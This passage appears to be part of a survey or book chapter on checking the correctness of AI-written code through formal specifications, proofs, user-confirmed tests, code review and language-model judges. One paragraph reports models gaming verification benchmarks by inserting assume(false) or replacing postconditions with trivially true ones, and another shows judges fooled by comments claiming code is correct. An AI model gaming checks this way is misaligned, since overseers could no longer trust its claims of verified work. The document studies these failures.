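False alarms can outnumber real bugs when the software is already good. Naziri and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 write property tests for features of ten established programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler Clang, and checked a sample of the failures by hand. With a tool that reads only the documentation, 4 of 30 failures were real bugs. With an agent that also reads the code, runs its tests and revises those it considers mistaken, 9 of 30 were real. The samples are too small to show that the agent was better. The rates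 are low partly because people have tested these programs for years, leaving few bugs for valid properties to find. Newly written code should give a higher share of real bugs.

Review removed most of these false alarms. In a larger search for bugs, another agent discarded failures it judged to be false alarms, and the researchers read each remaining case before reporting it. The programs' maintainers have confirmed 109 of the 180 reports and rejected three, and the rest are pending. The documentation stated the property behind 78% of the tests, so the reviewers could check most properties against a written source. For task 58, a reviewer would have one line of description and two examples to check against.

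## Formal specifications, proofs and the user's confirmation

A single property can show that an output is wrong. A postcondition that allows only one output for each input can also show that an output is right, so a user who has such a postcondition doesn't need a reference solution. A tool may be able to prove that a program meets the postcondition on every permitted input. The hard part is writing a postcondition that correctly describes what the user wants.

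### A postcondition for task 58

In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, a postcondition for task 58 takes two lines. Here *a* and *b* are lists of whole numbers and *r* is the result.

```
ensures forall x :: x in r <==> (x in a && x in b)
ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |r| ==> r[i] < r[j]
```

The first line means a number is in the result exactly when it is in both lists. The second requires each element to be smaller than every later one, so the result is sorted and has no repeats. The restriction to whole numbers is a precondition, a condition that every permitted input must meet. It excludes lists that mix numbers and words, so the specification doesn't need to define a result for them.

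If we replace the double arrow in the first line with a single one (`==>`), the line requires only that every element of the result be in both lists. The always-empty program from the previous section would then satisfy the whole specification, because an empty list has no element that could violate either line.

The table shows which results four versions of the postcondition accept when both lists are [6, 8, 1].

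| Postcondition | [1, 6, 8] (correct) | [] | [8, 1, 6] | [1, 1, 6, 8] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every element of the result is in both lists | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| The result has exactly the common elements | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Exactly the common elements, sorted | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Exactly the common elements, sorted, no repeats | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |

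GPT-4 made the single-arrow mistake in a Dafny specification for nearly the same task, and expert reviewers labelled the specification strong. *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) found the error with an automatic test described below.

### How a verifier proves a program correct

Suppose a program loops through list *a*, adds each element to *r* if it is in *b* and not already in *r*, and then sorts *r*. To prove the program correct for lists of any length, the verifier needs a loop invariant, which is a statement that remains true after every step of the loop. Here the invariant is that after *i* steps, *r* has no repeats and contains exactly those of the first *i* elements of *a* that are also in *b*.

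The verifier first checks that the invariant holds at the start, when *r* is empty and *i* is zero. It then assumes the invariant holds after *i* steps and checks that it still holds after one more. The program adds the next element to *r* if it is in *b* and not already in *r*, and otherwise leaves *r* unchanged. When the loop ends, *i* is the length of *a*, so *r* contains exactly the common elements. Sorting doesn't change which elements *r* contains, and a sorted list without repeats satisfies the second line of the postcondition.

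Dafny turns each of these steps into a logical formula and passes it to a solver, which looks for values that make the formula false. If the solver proves that no such values exist, the step holds for all lists. A Dafny version of the ChatGPT program would fail here, even though 2, 3 and 4 happen to come out in order in Python, because Dafny assumes nothing about the order in which a program takes elements out of a set.

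A failed proof doesn't show that the program is wrong, because the solver may have run out of time or the invariant may be too weak. If the specification is right and the verifier has no faults, requiring a proof has a detection rate of 100%. Its false-alarm rate is the share of correct programs for which nobody finds a proof.

*AlgoVeri* (2026) contrasts two kinds of verifier. Dafny and Verus, a similar tool for Rust, leave most of the reasoning to a solver and need only hints such as invariants. In Lean, the author builds the proof from explicit commands called tactics, and Lean checks the result.

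### Testing the specification

A specification is sound if it accepts every correct output and complete if it rejects every wrong one. Lahiri (2026) uses these definitions in *Intent Formalization*. Barr and colleagues swap the two terms when describing oracles, as do Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) when describing postconditions in *VERINA*.

In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) illustrate both kinds of error with a program that finds the largest number in a list. A postcondition that also requires the result to be zero or more is unsound and causes false alarms, because it rejects the correct answer, −2, for the list [−5, −2, −10]. A postcondition that requires only that the result be at least as large as every element is incomplete and lets wrong programs through, because it accepts 20 for [5, 2, 10].

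One way to test for these errors is to check a postcondition against correct and faulty programs. Endres and colleagues did this in nl2postcond, a 2024 method that Lahiri summarises. To test soundness, they ran a benchmark's reference solution on its tests and checked that the postcondition accepted every output. To test completeness, they had a model write faulty variants of the reference and measured the share that the postcondition rejected.

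That approach requires an executable postcondition, but one that refers to every whole number, as in task 58, may not be executable. Lahiri therefore used Dafny to try to prove the postcondition for particular inputs and outputs. For the lists [3, 4, 5, 6] and [5, 7, 4, 10], GPT-4's specification accepted the correct result, [4, 5]. Lahiri then mutated that result by dropping, adding or changing elements. The specification rejected [6], but it accepted [4] and [5], which each omit an element common to both lists. Its completeness score, the share of mutated outputs it rejected, was 0.6.

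Among the 64 specifications the tool could handle, it found at least two more that experts had wrongly labelled strong. It also found mistakes in the test cases. One test case gave the cube of 5 as 25, which made a correct specification look unsound.

Both ways of testing require correct outputs for at least some inputs, so the user still needs a small oracle, which can be enough if the test cases are good. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to annotate 110 existing Dafny programs. Together the models got 98.2% of the programs to verify within eight attempts. The test cases exposed every defect in the specifications, though a few were found only after the researchers added statements that were supposed to fail.

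### Turning prose into postconditions

Early results were mixed. Prasetya and colleagues report that the models Endres and colleagues tested on HumanEval failed to produce a correct postcondition for about 39% of the programs. The models were asked for a single assertion, which may have held them back. According to Lahiri, model-written postconditions caught one in eight real bugs collected from Java projects.

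Prasetya and colleagues took 40 tasks from HumanEval and changed them slightly so that models could not rely on memory. They asked 24 models for a Python function that decides whether an output is correct, and repeated each request ten times. They ran these functions on correct and incorrect outputs, some of which came from mutated programs.

All 24 models failed the same one of the 40 tasks, which involved finding the string with the longest "stutter", a run of the same letter. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close, but their postconditions also counted repeated digits as a stutter. Prasetya and colleagues concede that a human programmer might make the same mistake.

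The hand-written tests ran every branch of the reference programs but still missed many errors. About 333 of Claude 3.7's 400 postconditions passed them, but automatically generated tests then showed that 32 of those were wrong, which leaves about three quarters correct. Later results on a Lean benchmark suggest that current models are much better at writing specifications than the models in this experiment.

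### Proving a given specification and writing the right one

A comparison in *P³* (2026) shows that benchmarks for verified programs differ in what they give the model. Some supply a formal specification, and the model writes the program and the proof. Others supply only prose, so the model must write the specification as well. Benchmarks of the first kind don't test whether the model can formalise a user's request.

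Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, supplied the specifications. Nine models together solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, counting a task as solved if any model solved it. The best single model in each language solved 67.5%, 30.9% and 17.9%, respectively.

A model can cheat on such tasks by writing `assume(false)`, which lets Dafny prove anything, or by replacing the postcondition with one that is always true. Bursuc and colleagues blocked these tricks. They also inspected a sample of the successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language. In those cases, the models had proved their programs correct for a different task from the one intended.

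In 2025, Ye and colleagues scored code, specifications and proofs separately on 189 Lean tasks. OpenAI's o3, the best general-purpose model they tested, wrote correct code for 72.6% of the tasks, a correct specification for 52.3%, and a proof for only 4.9%.

*CLEVER* (2025) combines specification writing and proof in 161 tasks adapted from HumanEval. The model first writes a Lean specification from the prose description and proves it equivalent to a hidden, human-written reference specification. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference specification. At first, no system completed both stages for more than one task.

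A year later, in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran the benchmark with three coding agents. The table gives the results of a single run for each half. The agents themselves judged whether a specification was valid, meaning a fair reading of the description, and the researchers inspected the Claude agent's judgments.

| Model | Program proved against a sound reference specification | Own specification judged valid | Own specification proved equivalent to the reference |
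|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.7% | 97.5% | 34.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.3% | 87.0% | 34.8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 67.9% | 76.4% | 26.1% |

The last column is low mainly because the reference specifications were often wrong. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161, and the benchmark's makers reviewed and accepted all of these findings. In 48 of the 80, the error came from translating the idea into Lean. For example, 15 used "*P* and *Q*" instead of "if *P*, then *Q*". A specification that says "every number is in the list and is positive", instead of "every number that is in the list is positive", rejects all lists. Another 12 had operator precedence errors, as did HumanEval's `valid_date`.

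A program can often be proved correct against a flawed specification. Claude proved its program correct against the reference specification for 104 tasks, and 34 of those specifications were flawed. About a third of its machine-checked proofs were therefore valid but established the wrong thing. This happened more often when the flaw made the specification too weak, and so easier to satisfy.

For 13 other tasks, the reference was sound but the description allowed another reading, and none of Claude's specifications matched the reference. Asking Claude for every admissible reading produced a match for nine of the 24 tasks that had a sound reference but no match in the previous run. Even when one of the readings matches the reference, the list doesn't show which one the user has in mind.

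### Verified programs that are still wrong

A program can also be called "verified" when it has no postcondition. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) rebuilt an earlier system in which a model writes Dafny code and a compiler translates it into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to write 1,640 programs for HumanEval, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of them.

Dafny accepted 1,625 of the 1,640 programs, but 94.7% of those had no postcondition. The example in the system's prompt didn't have one either, so the model may have copied its form. Dafny proves that a program without a postcondition stops and avoids certain errors, but not that its output is right. Only 1,270 of the 1,640 programs passed HumanEval+, so at least 355 of the accepted programs, or 22%, failed it.

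Vempaty and colleagues also tested their own system, VCG, which translates Dafny into Rust. VCG requires each part of a program to have a postcondition that refers to a separately written specification. The table shows how many programs VCG fully verified on two benchmarks and how many of those failed hidden tests.

| Benchmark | Attempts | Fully verified | Verified but failed hidden tests |
|---|---|---|---|
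| MBPP tasks in Rust | 2,080 | 1,080 (51.9%) | 124 (11.5%) |
| LeetCode tasks from VeriContest | 6,870 | 1,545 (22.5%) | 229 (14.8%) |

If VCG delivered only fully verified programs, its coverage on the MBPP tasks would be 51.9% and its risk 11.5%, which is high for programs that come with a proof. Wrong specifications are the obvious explanation, though some failures could come from the translation into Rust or from errors in the tests.

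The specifications were worse than these failure rates suggest. Another 1,316 of the verified LeetCode programs passed the hidden tests. The researchers checked these programs' specifications by running them on correct and incorrect outputs and comparing their preconditions with the reference, and only 535 specifications passed. The remaining programs appeared correct, but their proofs established something other than what the task required.

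### Where the oracle problem goes

Bursuc and colleagues imagine a future in which people write only specifications and AI writes the programs. The strongest form of the argument for this is that a proof removes both difficulties with test cases. The proof covers every input, so nobody has to find the one with an 8 in it, and two lines of Dafny determine all the expected outputs, so they don't have to be written down.

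Lahiri replies that there is "no oracle for specification correctness other than the user". The tests above can check a specification against known outputs, and an equivalence proof can check it against another specification, but in both cases somebody has already decided what is correct. The CLEVER audit supports this, since specialists wrote CLEVER's reference specifications by hand and about half had errors.

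Still, moving the problem to the specification can make it much smaller. In VERINA, the median specification has 4 lines and the median program has 9. The specification of a sorting routine also stays the same however complicated the algorithm becomes. But this isn't true of every task. VERINA's longest specification has 62 lines, while its longest program has 38, and a specification of a company's discount rules may do little more than repeat the rules.

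Sometimes an outside authority has already settled what the program should do. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system in which AI agents translate published internet standards into a specialised formal language. A compiler then turns each formal description into code that is provably correct relative to it. The system has covered 20 network formats. The agents can still misread a standard, but there is a detailed document to check their translation against.

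Writing the specification separately also gives the user another chance to catch a mistake, because a correct program will often fail to meet a wrong specification. In the CLEVER audit, attempts to prove programs correct exposed about half of the flawed references. But agreement between a program and its specification, like agreement between programs written for the same task, may only reflect a shared mistake. If a model misreads a request, it can write a specification and a program that both follow the misreading, and the proof will succeed. Clover, a system from 2023, looks for such problems by checking that code, documentation and formal annotations agree with each other, but it would also miss a misreading that all three share.

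### Asking the user about test cases

Most people who ask a model for a program can't read Dafny, but they can usually tell whether a particular output is what they want. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced TiCoder, which relies on this ability. The system has a model write several candidate programs and several test cases, runs every program on every test, and shows the user one test at a time. TiCoder discards programs that fail a test the user accepts or pass a test the user rejects. The user can also answer that the test's input isn't permitted.

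In an example from Lahiri, the request is to find the elements that two lists share. The user accepts a test that requires the output [2, 3] for the inputs [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4]. The next test requires [2, 2] for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3], and the user rejects it. The user's answers to TiCoder show that the result should not contain repeats, which the request didn't mention, and the user never had to look at any code.

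TiCoder, described in *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024), chooses its questions so that either answer will remove many programs. It counts the programs that pass each test and those that fail, then scores the test by dividing the smaller count by the larger. With ten programs, a test that five pass scores 1, and either answer removes five programs. A test that nine pass scores 1/9, and the more likely answer removes only one.

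The researchers simulated a user by taking the answers from a reference solution. Across four models and two benchmarks, up to five answers raised pass@1 by about 46 percentage points on average. This is an upper estimate of the benefit, because the simulated user's answers are always correct.

Lahiri reports a study in which 15 programmers judged whether model-written code was correct. They were right 40% of the time without TiCoder and 84% of the time with it, and they reported less mental effort when using it. The study was small and used short benchmark tasks, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

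A user's answer can distinguish the two shopkeepers in the earlier example, which no number of additional programs can do. Asking how to round 2.5 shows whether the user wants 3 or 2. In Haeri and Ghelichi's experiment, a user could also have settled whether to allow lower-case Roman numerals by accepting or rejecting a test that requires an error for "iv".

But TiCoder might not ask the shopkeepers that question. If all the candidate programs use Python's `round` function, they all return 2, and a test that requires 3 fails on every one of them, so TiCoder scores it zero and ranks it last. The scoring rule favors tests on which the programs disagree, so it doesn't reveal a misreading that they all share. Reserving a question or two for tests that every program fails would help, although many of those tests will have the wrong expected output.

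Lahiri lists other obstacles to using the method on real projects. Sampling enough programs to find the disagreements takes a lot of computation when the code is large. When a program changes stored data or responds to events, there may be no single output to look at, so it is unclear what the user should confirm.

### The cost of human review

Professional developers usually confirm code through code review, in which another developer reads a change before the project accepts it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes a dispute over whether human review should continue. Some developers regard it as the bottleneck that keeps AI from delivering its promised gains, and others want a person to remain accountable at every step. At one extreme, the company StrongDM instructs its agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans."

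*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, and AI wrote about 90% of them. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number of approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

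An approval without a comment may follow a careful reading, so these figures don't prove that reviews got worse. Developers also didn't reverse a larger share of changes, since reversals per developer rose 1.4-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. But developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a fault, which may take a long time if the program is wrong only on rare inputs. The TiCoder study gives another reason for caution, because programmers who judged short functions without help were wrong more often than right.

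Open-source projects show a smaller change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI developers' projects on GitHub and found that someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. The gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few people who submit many unreviewed changes may account for most of it.

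Reviewers could save time by reading specifications instead of code. Lahiri points to class invariants, rules that a data structure must satisfy after every operation, such as that a list stays sorted. One well-chosen invariant can replace hundreds of postconditions for individual functions. But an error in the invariant would affect every function that relies on it, and reviewers may not catch it. The reviewers who labelled GPT-4's specification strong missed a wrong arrow even though the postcondition was only two lines long.

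## Language models as judges of code

Because human review is slow and fallible, many developers also ask a language model to review code. A model judge reads a plain-language task description and judges the program against it. It needs no formal specification or second program, so it suits a user who has one answer from a model and nothing to compare it with.

The simplest judge sees the description and the code. HoarePrompt, a method from 2025, adds notes on what the variables contain at each point in the program. TRAILS, from 2026, hides the code and shows the judge an input and the output the program returned for it.

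A language model can sometimes find a bug just by reading the code. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) describes how Claude Haiku rejected a faulty function for the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Haiku traced the call with 35 and 21 to a call with 14 and 21, and found that the next call would use the same two numbers, so the function would never finish. Its proposed correction returned 7, the right answer. A user can check a verdict like this by running the function on the failing input.

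### Scoring a judge

A judge that rejects everything has a detection rate of 100% and is useless. Researchers often combine both kinds of mistake in the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC). Let TP be the number of correct programs that the judge accepts, FN the correct ones it rejects, TN the wrong ones it rejects and FP the wrong ones it accepts. Then

MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

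A perfect judge has a Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) of 1, and one that accepts programs at random has an MCC of about 0. If a judge accepts 80 of 100 correct programs and 30 of 100 wrong ones, its MCC is 5,000/9,950, or about 0.50. When half of the programs are wrong and the judge misjudges the same share *e* of the correct programs and of the wrong ones, its MCC is 1 − 2*e*, so a judge that is wrong one time in five has an MCC of 0.6.

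### Notes on the program's state

*HoarePrompt* (Bouras, Dai and colleagues, 2025) takes its name from Hoare logic, which describes a piece of code by what is true before and after it runs. *HoarePrompt* writes these descriptions in English. For example, if *x* is a full name before the line `x = x.split()[0]`, then *x* is a first name after it. A model works out from the task description which inputs are valid, then describes what must be true after each piece of the program. *HoarePrompt* inserts the most important descriptions into the code as comments and asks the model whether the code is correct.

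One of the test programs was supposed to find the largest product of any sublist of a list. A wrongly indented line made it update its best result only once, after the loop had ended. Qwen2.5-72B detected the error in 35% of its attempts without the notes and in 85% with them.

Loops are the hardest part, as they are for a formal verifier. HoarePrompt has the model describe the first three passes through a loop separately, then gives it those descriptions as examples for describing the whole loop. In one program, a variable held the smallest difference between the first element of a list and any other element. When the model described the whole loop without these examples, it described the variable as the smallest difference between neighbours. It made the same mistake after describing one pass, but described the variable correctly after three passes.

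Bouras and colleagues tested the method on CoCoClaNeL, a set of 645 solutions that people had submitted to programming contests in 2024. About half are wrong, and the set deliberately includes failed attempts that came just before a correct one, so the errors tend to be subtle. These are the results for Qwen2.5-72B:

| Method | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for a verdict | 77.4% | 61.8% | 0.169 |
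| Ask for step-by-step reasoning first | 47.3% | 28.6% | 0.193 |
| HoarePrompt | 59.1% | 33.3% | 0.259 |
| Run model-written tests | 99.3% | 94.8% | 0.131 |

The tests did badly because the method required a program to pass all of them, about 17 on average, and many had wrong expected outputs. HoarePrompt has the highest MCC, but it is still a weak check. If half of all programs are correct, 62% of the programs it accepts are correct. It also used about 60 times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as the step-by-step judge.

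### Judging outputs without the code

Tambon and Papadakis designed TRAILS to address the risk that a judge will follow the code instead of the description. In their example, a program must determine whether Alice or Bob wins a coin game in which Alice moves first. A judge given the code worked through an example, reached the program's answer, "Bob", and accepted it, although the rules make Alice the winner. When the judge was given only the rules, the input and the output "Bob", it detected the contradiction.

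TRAILS first has a model write three scenarios from the description. Each scenario describes a kind of input that should lead to different behaviour, along with any conditions the input must meet. The model then writes inputs for each scenario, and the system runs the program on them. If the program crashes, the model gets the error message and tries to repair the input, for up to three rounds. The system then drops inputs that run the same lines of code as another input in the scenario, and keeps at most three per scenario.

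For each remaining input, the judge reads the description, the input and the program's output, reasons step by step and decides whether the output is correct. The program's score is the share of outputs that the judge approves, and TRAILS accepts the program if the score reaches a threshold. With nine inputs and a threshold of 0.8, the judge must approve at least eight outputs.

The table compares the MCC of TRAILS at that threshold with the MCCs of a plain step-by-step judge and a version of HoarePrompt that uses fewer tokens by describing each loop in one go. The last column gives TRAILS's token use as a multiple of the plain judge's.

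| Model and benchmark | Step by step | HoarePrompt | TRAILS | Token ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder, LiveCodeBench | 0.612 | 0.605 | 0.661 | 20 |
| Devstral Small 2, LiveCodeBench | 0.463 | 0.357 | 0.508 | 16 |
| Olmo 3.1, LiveCodeBench | 0.464 | 0.355 | 0.606 | 17 |
| Qwen3-Coder, CoCoClaNeL | 0.186 | 0.223 | 0.246 | 22 |
| Devstral Small 2, CoCoClaNeL | 0.212 | 0.223 | 0.261 | 18 |
| Olmo 3.1, CoCoClaNeL | 0.332 | 0.269 | 0.431 | 12 |

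The gain for Qwen3-Coder is modest. By the 1 − 2*e* rule, it is equivalent to lowering the error rate from about 19% to 17% on LiveCodeBench and from 41% to 38% on CoCoClaNeL. Tambon and Papadakis chose 0.8 because it gave the best results on these same tasks, so the gain on new tasks is likely to be slightly smaller.

A higher MCC doesn't always mean that fewer wrong programs get through. In the experiment, each judge assessed roughly 150 correct and 150 wrong programs from CoCoClaNeL in three separate runs. With Qwen3-Coder, the plain judge rejected 115 of the wrong programs in all three runs, but TRAILS rejected only 59. TRAILS made up for this by accepting 81 correct programs in all three runs, compared with 33 for the plain judge. Someone who mainly wants to avoid delivering a wrong program might well prefer the plain judge, which also costs about a twentieth as much.

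TRAILS can also miss crashes. When an input crashes the program and the model can't repair the input, TRAILS discards it, because either the input or the program could be at fault. One program had to count the steps needed to turn a number *x* into a number *y*. It worked when *x* was no larger than *y*, but otherwise called itself endlessly until it crashed. TRAILS had identified the case where *x* is larger as a scenario, but every input for it crashed, so the judge saw only outputs from the cases that worked and approved them. TRAILS rejects a program outright only when several scenarios in a row produce no usable input. A user could catch some of these crashes by deciding in advance which inputs are valid, as EvalPlus does with its contracts, and treating a crash on any valid input as a failure.

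The judge misses other errors because no scenario tests for them. One program counted only substrings that start at the first character, and few runs produced a scenario about substrings that start later. When a run did include such an input, the judge usually recognised that the output was wrong.

The experiment used three medium-sized models, all of which either lacked built-in reasoning or had it switched off to keep the comparison fair. The results therefore don't show whether TRAILS would improve on a strong reasoning model that simply reads the code.

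### Stronger judges

Models that reason at length before answering are much better judges. *CodeJudgeBench* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on 5,352 pairs of answers to competition problems. The judge has to pick the one correct answer in each pair, so guessing scores 50%. On pairs of programs, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 79%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which doesn't reason at length first, scored 58%. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, scored 71% and beat 70-billion-parameter models trained specially for judging.

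Most users need a model to assess a single program, which is harder than picking the better of two. When ten of the models scored each program separately on a scale of one to five, they gave both programs in a pair the same score about half the time. QwQ-32B, for instance, scored the correct program higher in 46% of pairs and the wrong one higher in only 7%, but gave both the same score in the other 47%.

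In November 2026, Farrag tested six current models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, as judges of short Python and Java programs. When asked only for a single verdict, they rejected 3.7% of the correct programs and accepted 1.0% of the wrong ones. If 90% of a model's programs are correct, 99.9% of the programs accepted by a judge with those error rates would be correct. About a quarter of the programs it rejects would also be correct.

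Also asking the judges for an explanation and a fix raised their false-alarm rate to 5.9%. But when they correctly rejected a program under that prompt, their fix passed the task's tests 93.1% of the time.

These false-alarm rates are far lower than those in an earlier study of the same programs, *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026). Jin and Chen found that models rejected many more correct programs when asked for explanations and fixes. By Farrag's calculation, their models rejected 60.7% of correct programs on average. With the same prompt and scoring, the newer models rejected 20.3%. Much of the remaining difference came from the benchmark, which counted some correct rejections as false alarms. Farrag searched for inputs that made the rejected programs fail and found 79 faulty programs that had already passed an audit against stronger tests.

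The 1.0% rate of missed errors probably understates the rate in ordinary use. Farrag looked for hidden faults only in programs that a judge had rejected, so a fault that every judge missed would still count as a correct acceptance. The wrong programs also contained planted bugs, which seem easier to find than real ones. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of correct and faulty modules in Verilog, a hardware design language. Most of the faulty modules were real failures by models that write Verilog. On the same designs, the judges missed far fewer planted bugs than real ones.

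Even with real bugs, Mahmud's judges erred mostly by rejecting correct code, with more than five false alarms for every missed bug. Farrag reports from the study that individual models rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules, while all but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty ones. Asking a weak judge to reason before giving its verdict sharply reduced its false alarms, but sampling several verdicts and taking a vote did not help. Mahmud also found that the judges sometimes rejected faulty code on the basis of false technical claims, so a user who acted on the explanation could change the wrong thing.

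### What else affects the verdict

When a judge compares two programs, their order can influence its choice. Jiang and colleagues found that swapping the programs changed accuracy by up to 14%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tended to prefer whichever came second, while Gemini 2.5 Pro was affected least. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) also reports strong order effects when models predict which of two pieces of code a developer will prefer. Running each comparison in both orders exposes this bias, which doesn't arise when a judge evaluates a single program.

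Text that doesn't affect how a program runs can also sway a judge. *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested this by changing variable names, adding meaningless complexity, or adding comments that claimed the code was correct or came from an authority. Such changes could make a judge accept a wrong program it had previously rejected, and having the judge write test cases first did not fix this. Comments can also help slightly. In *CodeJudgeBench*, average accuracy was 69.3% when judges saw the code without comments, 70.3% with comments, and 71.4% when they saw the whole answer containing the code. TRAILS hides comments from the judge, which gives up this small benefit but prevents false claims in comments from influencing the judge.

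Researchers have also looked for signs that judges favour their own code. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) uses a bias coefficient, the average of the judge's verdicts (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect) minus the average of the test results. A positive value means the judge is too generous. However, the coefficient also depends on how often each author's programs are wrong. A judge that accepted everything would score 0.1 on an author whose programs are wrong 10% of the time and 0.4 on one whose programs are wrong 40% of the time, without favouring either. Comparing how often the judge rejects each author's wrong programs would avoid this problem.

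*CodeJudgeBench* gives only weak evidence that models are worse at judging their own code. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73% when judging pairs of its own programs and 90% on pairs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The average over 12 judges showed almost the same gap, with 62% on Gemini's pairs and 79% on Claude's, so Gemini's programs were harder to judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about one point below the average on Gemini's pairs and six points below it on its own, which might reflect a real difficulty with its own mistakes.

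Statistical checks can miss errors in studies of bias. Ballı found that one judge did 32 percentage points worse on Turkish texts than on English ones, and the result held when the sample grew from 50 to 500. The gap came from a length limit that had cut the false Turkish answers to a few words. Only reading the raw answers exposed the problem, and the gap disappeared once the limit was fixed.

### Confidence from token probabilities

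A model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and these probabilities can serve as a confidence score without a second request. The usual summary is their geometric mean, but one unlikely token barely lowers it in a program of ordinary length. If a program has 100 tokens, 99 with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.3, the geometric mean is 0.978, compared with 0.99 if every token had probability 0.99. The minimum, 0.3, reflects the unlikely token much better.

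Bouchard and colleagues compared such scores for five models. On Python tasks, a measure of the model's uncertainty at its least certain token had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80, while the geometric mean ranged from 0.58 to 0.76. In *Code Is More Than Text* (2026), a score of the same kind had an AUROC of 0.72 on the code tokens of Qwen3-14B but 0.375 on the comment tokens alone, which is worse than guessing. The model tended to be less certain about the wording of comments when its code was correct.

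A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the programs with a score of 0.8 are correct. To measure this, researchers group programs by score and average the gap between each group's mean score and its share of correct programs. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on Python, the geometric mean had a calibration error of only 0.015, but its AUROC was 0.58, barely better than guessing. This is possible because the model solved 91% of the tasks. If every program got a score of 0.91, the scores would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help a user find the wrong programs. On database queries, where the same model solved only 45% of the tasks, the calibration error rose to 0.52. Functional entropy, which compares several programs, had a higher calibration error on Python, 0.15, but was far better at separating correct programs from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.83.

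A model can also judge its own code. In a method called P(True), the model reads its program and answers whether the program is correct, and the score is the probability it gives to the word "True". The AUROC was 0.75 to 0.83 on Python but only 0.53 to 0.69 on Java. Asking the model to state its confidence in words, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", was less reliable on Python, with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.80.

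Token probabilities measure how likely the model was to write this program, and a model can be very likely to write a wrong one.

### Automated reviewers in daily use

Companies that use model judges on real projects have to keep false alarms rare enough that developers don't start to ignore the judges. Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the company first simply asked a model to find bugs in a change, and got vague suggestions, imaginary syntax errors and advice to add error handling that was already there. Its current system runs up to seven specialised reviewers, each with a list of things to ignore, and another model removes duplicates and doubtful findings. The rules favour approval, so a single warning doesn't block a change, and a human reviewer can override the system by writing "break glass".

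*Finding GPT-4's Mistakes with GPT-4* describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI system whose developers could trade off how many real bugs it found against how many it invented. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes the newer reviewer in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. By October 2025, this reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Giving it access to the whole project and letting it run code helped it find more serious problems with fewer false alarms.

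Their rule is that a comment is worth making only if this quantity is positive:

P(correct) × saving − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes another ten. If catching a real bug would save an hour, the comment is worth making when it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If catching the bug would save only ten minutes, the chance has to be above 75%. A reviewer that follows this rule will stay silent about many small faults it suspects, so its silence is weaker evidence of correctness than an acceptance by one of Farrag's judges.

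OpenAI mainly measures how developers respond to the comments. They changed their code after 52.7% of the comments, and over 80% of their reactions to comments were positive. OpenHands' *The Verification Stack* (2026) uses a similar measure, the share of the bot's suggestions that appear in the final code, as counted by a language model. It also reports that the average time to merge a change fell by 58%.

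These figures are some evidence about false alarms, though an author can ignore a good comment or follow a bad one. They provide almost none about detection, because a missed bug produces no comment to count. OpenAI measured how many problems its reviewer could find again, but the test set contained only problems that somebody had already noticed. Trębacz and colleagues say that merged changes have needed fewer later bug fixes, which would be better evidence, but they give no figure. They also warn that teams could come to treat a clean review as a guarantee.

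### Misreading the task twice

The best argument for a model judge is that it reads the description itself. On task 58, a judge can detect that the program returns a set when the description requires "sorted" output. Farrag's 79 faulty programs show that this can work even where a benchmark's own tests missed the faults. One of the other programs excluded from that study had the same defect as the trusted reference solution, so no comparison with the reference could have exposed it.

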